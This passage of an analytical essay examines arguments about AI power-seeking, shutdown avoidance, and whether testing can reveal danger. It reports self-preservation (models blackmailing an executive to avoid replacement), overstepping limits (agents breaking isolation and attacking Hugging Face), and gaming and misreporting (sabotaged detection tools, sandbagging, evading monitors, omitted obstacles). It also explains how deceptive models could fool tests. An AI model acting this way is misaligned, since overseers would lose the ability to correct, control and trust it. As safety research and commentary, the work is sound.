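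In the growth model, a rule requiring a 14-day wait makes little difference when each generation takes many months. It matters once AI shortens the cycle, because it sets a minimum time for each round in which a new model helps build the next. A 90-day wait allows about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. A law with the longer wait would prevent the later stages of the explosion in the table for r = 2, while delaying developers relatively little now.

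The rule wouldn't limit how much each round achieves. If every round doubled capability, four rounds a year would still increase it sixteenfold. Developers could also continue their research during the wait by using the previous model. And since they can improve a model repeatedly after its initial training, a law would have to define when a modified model counts as a new one. Otherwise, companies could improve their models in small steps and never trigger the wait.

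Some critics object more to the regulator than to the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who would enforce the rule. He also thinks established companies would end up writing the rules to suit themselves. The second complaint has some merit, though a rule that applies only to frontier models would exempt most smaller companies.

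Amodei's case for the wait rests on his broader belief that the size of the risk depends on human decisions. He writes that the question was never just whether to build AI but also how, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is his main difference from Good, who thought the explosion would follow automatically. The difference is limited, because Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks developers can build AI safely. The waiting period depends on the same assumption, since sixty or ninety days of study would help only if people could find out in that time what was wrong with the model.

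## Unintended goals and the pursuit of power

Amodei's waiting period would give people two or three months to find out what is wrong with a new model. One possible problem, described in step three of the argument, is that the model has an aim nobody meant to give it.

Developers can't write down everything people want in a form that a computer can maximise, so they reward something they can measure. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for how high one face of the red brick was when it let go. The robot learned to turn the brick over, which raised that face without any stacking. This is a very small-scale example of Wiener's point about purposes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the case to illustrate reward misspecification, though Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts most of what follows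 in this step.

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and checking the reward won't reveal it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. When they moved it to levels with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. It had learned to pursue something that accompanied the rewarded behaviour during training, rather than the rewarded behaviour itself.

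Neither of these agents is dangerous. But people who warn about superintelligence also argue that greater intelligence would not correct an unintended goal, and that many different goals give a system reasons to gain power.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and defended both claims. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at working out how to reach an end. An agent can use this skill to predict the results of its actions, but not to determine which result to prefer, a point philosophers usually trace to David Hume. A superintelligence could devote itself to calculating digits of pi, and thinking harder would not lead it to stop, because it would not be making a factual mistake.

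The usual objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a truly intelligent being would grasp moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replied that even if such truths exist and move everyone who grasps them, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning, the abilities that make it dangerous, without grasping them. The reply works, though partly because he defined intelligence so narrowly. The thesis is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only which minds are possible, and training may have no real chance of producing some of them.

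Instrumental convergence is more informative about behaviour. Omohundro's argument, outlined earlier, applies to a system that chooses actions by their expected results. Such a system has fairly obvious reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, but its reason to protect its goal is less obvious. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and learns that an arsonist wants to make it enjoy burning them. The agent will try to stop him because the change would be a disaster by its present values, even though it would be perfectly happy afterwards.

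Bostrom added better technology and better thinking to the list, and concluded that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. The argument requires a system that chooses actions by their results and has a goal big enough to make these intermediate goals worth pursuing. For example, a chess program gains nothing by protecting its power supply if nobody is near the plug and the game ends in five minutes.

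### What Turner and colleagues proved

For years the argument had no proof. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and four co-authors proved it for a simplified world in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; formally published in 2021). They described an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. Each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and the optimal policy collects the most reward over time. They kept the environment fixed and examined how the optimal policy changes when the rewards change.

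Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is "switched off", and must stay permanently in whichever one it reaches. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the states in 24 ways, and "switched off" gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. None of these rewards has anything to do with survival. The agent usually does better by avoiding shutdown because three of the four states are alternatives to it, and one of those three usually has the highest reward.

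The general result applies when the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, with the states relabelled. Given a further condition about which states the agent can reach, at least as many ways of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states favour the action with more options as favour the other. Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the best reward the agent can expect from a state, averaged over many reward functions. By this measure, keeping options open usually gives the agent more power.

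Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened part of the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They raised the lower bound on the share of shufflings that favour avoiding shutdown in a toy environment from half to three-quarters. They also suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

The proof leaves out much of what matters about real systems. It covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal. It assumes that the agent can see its whole environment, which it usually can't. It also counts every shuffling equally, although developers don't choose rewards at random. A developer who wants a model to accept shutdown will try to reward that, and the proof doesn't show how often such attempts will fail.

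The paper also does not prove that seeking power harms people. An agent that wants to cure malaria, for example, has more power in the paper's sense once it has a laboratory. Turner and his co-authors only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. In one of their examples, with rewards drawn at random, the move that gives the agent more power is the best one only a third of the time. They said they had not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They did show that someone can expect agents to avoid shutdown without assuming they are like people, which answers one common criticism.

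### The off-switch game

Developers could try to give a machine a stronger reason to accept being switched off than to resist it. Russell's hotel-booking robot, described earlier, comes from this line of work. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general version, in which a robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it continue or switch it off.

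Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she knows which case it is, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because her decision depends on information it lacks.

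The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good. The last column below gives her error rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile, assuming she is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for an informed person | Advantage of waiting over the next best choice | Mistakes that cancel the advantage |
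|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Any |

At 0.6, the robot should wait even for someone who gets it wrong two times in five. At 0.99, it should wait only if she is wrong no more than about one time in 50. At 1, waiting has no advantage even if she never makes a mistake, and it leaves the robot worse off if she ever does. This can happen even when the robot is wrong. If it is certain that a harmful action is worth +10, it will treat her attempt to stop it as a mistake.

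Sometimes a machine should overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a system that can disregard a toddler might do the same to an adult whose judgment it rates as poor enough. The obvious remedy is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is less than fully rational, some uncertainty is necessary if the machine is to leave the switch alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a machine that is very uncertain has to check with people so often that it is hardly any use.

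A bigger limitation is that the robot in the game already wants what is best for the person. A robot that wants a Lego brick's face to be high learns nothing about the brick's height when the person reaches for the switch, so it has no reason to wait for her. A robot also has no reason to wait if it treats her decision as a random event, like a lightning strike. The game therefore shows how to keep a well-meaning but uncertain machine under control, and developers would first have to build a well-meaning machine.

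### LeCun and Russell

Yann LeCun disputes the premise of this reasoning because he thinks the drive to dominate comes from human evolution. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people have this drive because they evolved in groups where status helped them survive and reproduce. They argued that machines, which have no such history, will lack the drive unless somebody builds it in.

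Russell replies that they don't need one. He had already made the point in a sentence that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors repeat: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In an online debate with LeCun that year, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If someone might switch it off and it has a way to stop them, the optimal policy is to stop them, however small the risk, because this makes the coffee slightly more likely to arrive.

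LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself after delivering the coffee, and that only very foolish engineers would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He said engineers could add more safeguards if the machine misbehaved in an unforeseen way.

Russell has the stronger argument about drives. LeCun implicitly accepts it in his second answer, since an objective needs safeguards only if it could lead to trouble without them. Their remaining disagreement is about engineering. Safeguards are hard to write for the same reason the Lego brick reward was, and adding them later works only if the machine lets people change its objective. Still, LeCun is right that the coffee robot is an odd example. Nobody trains today's models on a single reward alone, and Russell's example can't show how a model with more complicated training would behave.

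### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad makes the same point more carefully. He distinguishes three claims that go by the name of instrumental convergence: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He argues that only the third claim is frightening and that most of the supporting arguments concern the first.

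He gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine could likewise find power useful but decline to take it if doing so would seriously harm others. To establish that machines will seize power despite such harm, someone has to show that training will produce machines that care too little about it.

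He also attacks the use of Turner's theorem with a thought experiment about a place called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland now has more options than anywhere else, so by the same counting, most agents should go there. If they would, developers have an easy way to neutralise them. But if a clever agent would stay away because it sees that all those states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, including behaviour around shutdown.

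This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's original argument, which doesn't rely on counting. A chess robot can't win games in Dreamland, however large Dreamland is, so it still has a reason to stay out.

Thorstad is less convincing when he turns to evidence. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that models with this much understanding are far less likely to pursue a badly stated goal to extremes. But he had asked the model a question about ethics, with no incentive to give the wrong answer. More useful experiments give a model a task and an incentive to misbehave, then record what it does.

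### The blackmail tests

Anthropic published the best known of these experiments in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm, typically with a goal such as promoting American industry. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

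The researchers then removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. The models could still read about the affair, but they did not use it. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it. Some models went ahead even after their reasoning described what they were about to do as unethical. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument, because those models had the moral understanding that he found reassuring.

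The blackmail resembles the behaviour Omohundro described, but one detail doesn't fit his argument. In an earlier version of the test, reported when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, the emails said that the replacement shared the model's values and was more capable. A system pursuing only its goal should have accepted such a successor, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 84 per cent of runs. Perhaps it was imitating the threatened machines in the many stories it was trained on, or perhaps it had acquired something like a wish to continue operating. Either would be an unintended aim that doesn't follow from the goal the researchers gave it.

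The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the percentages don't estimate how often models blackmail people. Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use. Some models also suspected that they were in a test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### How bad training spreads

Two other studies from 2025 concern where unintended aims come from. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none.

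A control experiment suggests why. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a computer security class. The model trained on these examples stayed well behaved, so the code itself didn't cause the bad behavior. The original model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people bad code, and to have become more like that assistant in general. OpenAI researchers later found patterns inside such a model that they described as a toxic persona, and reversed most of the effect by training it on a few hundred good examples.

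In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al.) reported a similar result under conditions closer to real training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. When asked to help build a tool to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

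When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the model had previously decided it must be a "bad person", and that the new instructions let it go on thinking of itself as a good one. He says this solved the problem, which slightly overstates the result, since some of the wider misbehaviour remained.

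These studies are strong evidence for the first half of step three, that training can produce aims nobody intended. They are much weaker evidence that such aims tend to lead to the pursuit of power. A model that becomes generally nasty after learning to write bad code isn't using nastiness as a means to some other goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident happened on real servers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the startup Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it later paused some of its training.

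METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This fits the argument about unintended goals very well. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, and the agents pursued the measurement, much as the robot pursued the height of the brick. It fits instrumental convergence less exactly. The agents did gain access to a system that didn't belong to them as a means to something else, and nobody had told them to want that access. But METR didn't find that they were trying to avoid shutdown or gather resources for the long term. They may have reasoned that knowing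 the scoring would help, or training may have rewarded probing scoring systems so often that they did it out of habit. METR's finding about motive also depends on how far the agents' messages and recorded reasoning show what was driving them.

OpenAI's founders hoped in 2015 that many well-behaved AIs would restrain the occasional bad one. In this case, most of the agents took part in the attack, and the roughly 500 that stayed out did not stop it. Some of those 500 may not have known about it, but the case does not support relying on a majority of AIs to police the rest.

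### Amodei's middle position

Amodei published his essay in January 2026, six months before the attack. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He calls them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, and he is mainly interested in whether they would.

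Amodei rejects two answers. The first is that it can't happen, because developers train models to do as people ask, and nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner killing people. He replies that models have already shown deception, blackmail, scheming and much else that their developers didn't want. He compares training to growing something rather than building it.

The other answer is that it must happen. As he describes the reasoning, developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different environments, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power in general, and then seeks it in the real world at people's expense. This is a fair summary of one version of the argument, which applies instrumental convergence to the training process.

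Amodei objects that the pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks they assume, without saying so, that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and chooses whatever means will achieve it. Anthropic's research instead suggests that models pick up a large range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them. That training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

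He then offers what he considers a more robust reason to worry, which is that models behave in many odd ways for many reasons, and some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some of it destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for what it does to animals, or that it is playing a video game and has to beat everyone else. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without calculating that power is useful. He concludes that disaster is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but that the risk is real and hard to remove.

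Amodei warns of the same danger as Omohundro and Bostrom, but he gives a different reason for it and is less certain. His reason fits the 2025 experiments better than theirs. One model blackmailed an executive to prevent a loyal successor from replacing it, and another turned nasty after writing insecure code. Their behavior looks more like the expression of a personality than a calculation about how to reach a goal. Amodei's account also covers more routes to disaster, so a complete refutation of instrumental convergence would answer the pessimists' argument but not his.

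He answers three objections. Critics say that the experiments entrap models in contrived situations where misbehaviour is the obvious move. He replies that real training may contain such traps too, and that developers might recognise them only afterwards. This reply is persuasive because the cheating experiment used real training tasks. Others suggest that many AI systems could keep one another in check. He points out that companies use similar training methods and may build on very few base models, so many systems could go wrong in the same way at once. The attack on Hugging Face soon afterwards was an example of this. He also doubts that companies can rely on testing before release to catch a misaligned model, because the model may recognise the test and behave well during it.

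Amodei sees a model's character as the problem, so he wants developers to train models to have good character. Anthropic does this with a document it calls a constitution, which explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Amodei's goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of the constitution. He also wants researchers to look inside models for signs of trouble, and companies to monitor their models and publish what they find. He thinks laws should start by requiring this disclosure, and that stricter rules should wait until the evidence is stronger.

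### Whether the assumption is hidden

People more worried than Amodei complained that he had misdescribed their views. They say the claim he calls a hidden assumption is a conclusion they have argued for at length.

Yudkowsky had already answered the objection that the argument assumes a machine with a single goal. In his view, writers use the example of a machine whose only goal is making paperclips because it is easy to follow. The number of goals makes no difference, because a machine with the goal of making paperclips and staples, or with a hundred goals, would still find more resources useful for achieving them, and people would still be in the way.

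The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a fuller reply in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). He agrees with Amodei that today's language models aren't ruthless. An AI system can do impressive things by imitating people who do them, or by searching for actions that bring about a particular result. Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. In his view, systems that search for results are ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. The robot with the Lego brick is a small example of such a system.

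Byrnes then argues that imitation can't produce superintelligence. He asks readers to picture millions of AI systems in a sealed box for thousands of years. Humanity, starting with no textbooks, invented writing, science and industry. Systems that only imitate would have nobody to imitate once they reached the limits of human knowledge. To go further, they would need a way to tell good new ideas from bad ones, and he thinks this has to come from pursuing results. Whether developers add that ability to language models or build something else that has it, the restraint that came from imitating people fades.

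The complaint about the word "hidden" is justified. In 2008 Omohundro stated the assumption that a system chooses actions by their results, and Yudkowsky and Soares spend much of their book arguing that training on hard tasks produces such systems. Amodei doesn't name the people he is criticising or answer their reasons. He may find those reasons weak, but he is wrong to suggest that nobody gave any.

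Yudkowsky is right that having many goals doesn't in itself make a model safe. But Thorstad has many goals too, and he doesn't rob banks, because some of those goals concern how he treats people and matter more to him than the money. The risk depends on whether a model has commitments of that sort and keeps them when breaking them would benefit it. The critics expect such commitments to give way in a sufficiently capable system, while Amodei expects that developers can train them to last, but neither side has shown that it is right.

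Byrnes's account explains more than Amodei's, since it covers both the decent behaviour of most models and the ruthlessness of older game-playing programs. Its weak point is the claim that today's models owe nearly everything to imitation. Much of the progress of the past two years has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards results. If models are still mostly decent despite a growing share of such training, imitation and the pursuit of results may be more compatible than he allows. One reader of his post similarly objected that people pursue results too, but have social instincts that stop most of them from being ruthless, and a model might learn those instincts as well. But models also learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were targeting a scoring system.

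Amodei's evidence is weak in a different way because it comes from models that people can still correct, but he uses it to judge what would happen with a "country of geniuses." He concedes that models become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, and the critics expect trouble as coherence increases. His plan to wait for stronger evidence before asking for stronger laws is reasonable if the change comes gradually. But if a model stops showing restraint only once it is more capable than the people supervising it, that evidence may arrive too late to use, unless tests can find the problem first.

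## Why testing may not reveal the danger

Tests may not find such a problem early, because a capable model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. If the model has an aim its developers would remove, it has a reason to hide that aim until the test is over. Engineers can test a bridge by parking lorries on it because a bridge behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may not. Step four of the argument is that good behaviour under test is therefore weak evidence of safety.

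### Bostrom's treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI's good behavior during testing doesn't show that it is safe. If developers keep a new AI in a sealed environment, watch it, and release it only if it cooperates, a hostile AI would cooperate too in order to get out. While it is weak, it would lose an open conflict, so it does better to be helpful and wait. It would turn on people once they could no longer stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

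A good safety record could mislead people. Bostrom imagines years in which crude AI systems, such as early driverless cars, cause accidents and smarter ones cause fewer. People would conclude from solid data that smarter AI is safer. This would be true of every system they had seen, but none of those systems would have been powerful enough to gain anything by turning against people.

The argument has four premises:

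- The AI has an aim that conflicts with what its developers want.
- It cares enough about later results to make waiting worthwhile.
- It knows that people would retrain or delete it if it revealed the aim.
- It can hide the aim without slipping up.

The last premise is the most doubtful for now. A model will probably try to deceive people before it is any good at it, so developers should catch some clumsy attempts first, and they have caught quite a few. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report on this at length. Testing succeeded in this case, but developers don't know how many attempts they have missed.

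Bostrom also describes a turn without deceit. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy does what the sponsor likes until it can make him happier by putting electrodes in his brain. The weaker version had no better option and was not pretending, so no test would have caught it in a lie.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first try

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that testing could miss the danger even if the AI hides nothing. In their view, developers have to work out their methods before any AI could overpower humanity, on systems they can switch off and retrain. Those methods then have to work the first time on a system that nobody can switch off, because a failure would leave no one to correct it. Their book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't repair by hand after launch.

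This argument assumes that some failures will be impossible to undo and that nobody can rehearse them safely. Both follow almost automatically from the idea of a system that could overpower everyone. Most of the disagreement is about a third assumption, that the first such system will differ enough from earlier ones for proven methods to fail. Hidden hostility would be one such difference, as would a new option like the electrodes.

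### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe. A safe model passes a test with probability 0.99, so 891 of the 900 safe models pass. An unsafe model that recognises tests passes with probability 0.95, so 95 of the 100 unsafe models pass. Of the 986 models that pass, 95 are unsafe, so passing the test lowers the probability that a model is unsafe only from 10 per cent to about 9.6 per cent.

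If an unsafe model passes with probability 0.2, only 20 of the 100 unsafe models pass, and a pass lowers the risk to 20 in 911, or about 2.2 per cent. Safe models pass at the same rate in both cases. The value of a pass as evidence depends on how much less often unsafe models pass than safe ones.

The next table assumes that an unsafe model always passes when it recognises the test, and passes one time in five when it doesn't.

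| Share of tests an unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model which passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 92% | 9.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 10.1% |

In the last row, a pass makes it slightly more likely that the model is deceptive, because safe models sometimes fail by accident and a perfectly deceptive model never fails.

Running more tests helps less than it might seem. If an unsafe model has a 95 per cent chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. Real tests aren't independent, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise others like it, so the true figure would be higher.

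Failing a test is much more informative than passing it. Even when unsafe models pass 95 per cent of the time, a model that fails has a 36 per cent chance of being unsafe. OpenAI therefore had good reason to act on GPT-6.1 Astra's bad results, but would have had much less reason to relax if they had been good.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of it. They trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the training greatly reduced such behaviour. But the models also became more likely to state in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert behaviour fell when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and rose when they edited it to weaken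 the belief. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested.

Newer models are no easier to test. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi reviews in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, though the newer one more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi argues that equal scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as awareness rises. The table supports him on this, but he goes too far when he says it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always detect when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. He is extrapolating from a couple of models.

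A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, just as an honest driver may notice the examiner and drive no differently. Recognising the test doesn't make the model more likely to be unsafe, but it makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, so a developer who sees this should look for other evidence.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers' other evidence has come mainly from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. If a model plans a deception in this reasoning, the plan is visible even if the final answer looks innocent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

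GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, and points out that several OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. The overview also reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

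OpenAI adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It is hard to tell how much of that difference reflects better conduct, because the monitors may be worse at catching Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's. If they had caught 80 per cent of Sol's and only 40 per cent of Astra's, the flags would have halved without any improvement in conduct. A gap that large between the catch rates is unlikely, because monitors see what a model does as well as what it writes.

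OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to think this limit will weaken. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write, both imperfect proxies for monitorability. Lower perplexity and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale up. OpenAI also uses falling perplexity to measure progress, so it should expect its models to become harder to monitor as it makes progress.

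However, how much of a model's reasoning people can follow depends partly on how companies design it. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes text through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

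In November, Brockman made a point similar to the experts'. He said that reading models' reasoning may become less effective as the models do more computation without showing it, according to Business Today. This resembles Wiener's worry that people may understand a machine too late to stop it, though Wiener was describing a general limit on human speed rather than a problem with one method. Brockman can also influence the trend he describes, because he is president of the company that chose Astra's design.

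### Learning from small failures

The main reply to this argument is that developers can release systems step by step and fix what goes wrong while failures are still small, so they don't have to predict everything from tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model built for long tasks, which misbehaved in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

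The episode supports both sides. It shows that tests before deployment can miss important problems, as step four claims, and that people can find and fix those problems afterwards. People could recover from the attack on Hugging Face too, but it harmed an outside company that had not agreed to take that risk.

People who find the one-try argument convincing answer that the last step may differ in kind from the earlier ones. Every lesson so far came from a system that people could switch off afterwards. A system that could stop people from switching it off might also have options that no earlier system had, so its predecessors' good behaviour would be a poor guide to its own. Also, if developers keep correcting the misbehaviour they detect, the remaining faults will increasingly be the ones they can't detect, even if no model is trying to hide anything.

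How much this matters depends on how much more capable each system is than the last, as Collier argued in objecting to the book. If the first system capable of taking over is only slightly more capable than a model that people have studied for a year, most of what they learned should still apply. If AI-driven research produces several generations in a few months, developers may reach that system before they have understood the previous ones. The argument that developers can learn from small failures is therefore strongest when progress is slow, which is a good reason for the sort of waiting period Amodei proposes. The step to a system capable of taking over could still be dangerous, although the one-try argument doesn't show that this step will be large.

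### Looking inside models

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity rather than from what it writes or does. Amodei made his fullest case for it in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to a medical scan that could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, and hoped that such methods would reliably detect most problems by 2027. His reasoning is directly relevant to evaluation awareness, because a test shows what a model did in one situation, but someone who understood the mechanism might predict what it would do in a situation that nobody can safely stage.

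The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much such a scan would help. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of unsafe models and 5 per cent of safe ones, and works equally well whether or not a model recognises tests. A clean scan would then lower the 9.6 per cent risk left after the earlier test to about 1.1 per cent. If there were a one-in-five chance that the scan doesn't work on a new kind of model, and flags 5 per cent of safe and unsafe ones alike, the risk after a clean scan would be about 2.9 per cent. Most of that risk would come from the chance that the scan doesn't work.

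To settle the matter, researchers would first have to find hidden aims without knowing in advance what they were, and rarely miss one. In an early attempt published in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. But the successful teams also searched the training data, so access to the internals only partly explains their success. The test also used an aim that Anthropic had planted deliberately, rather than one that arose unintentionally.

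Researchers would also have to show that the method finds aims that arise by accident and that it keeps working as models become more capable. The second requirement brings back the one-try problem, because researchers can prove the method only on models they control. They could reduce the problem by building a scan on one generation of models and using it unchanged on the next several. No published work has come close to this, but a method that had worked across five generations would deserve much more trust on the sixth than one that had to be rebuilt each time.

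According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse model internals at OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there examining four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't tried it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim is the most important because if monitors couldn't detect such reasoning, finding no subversion elsewhere would be weak evidence that there was none.

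### Safety cases

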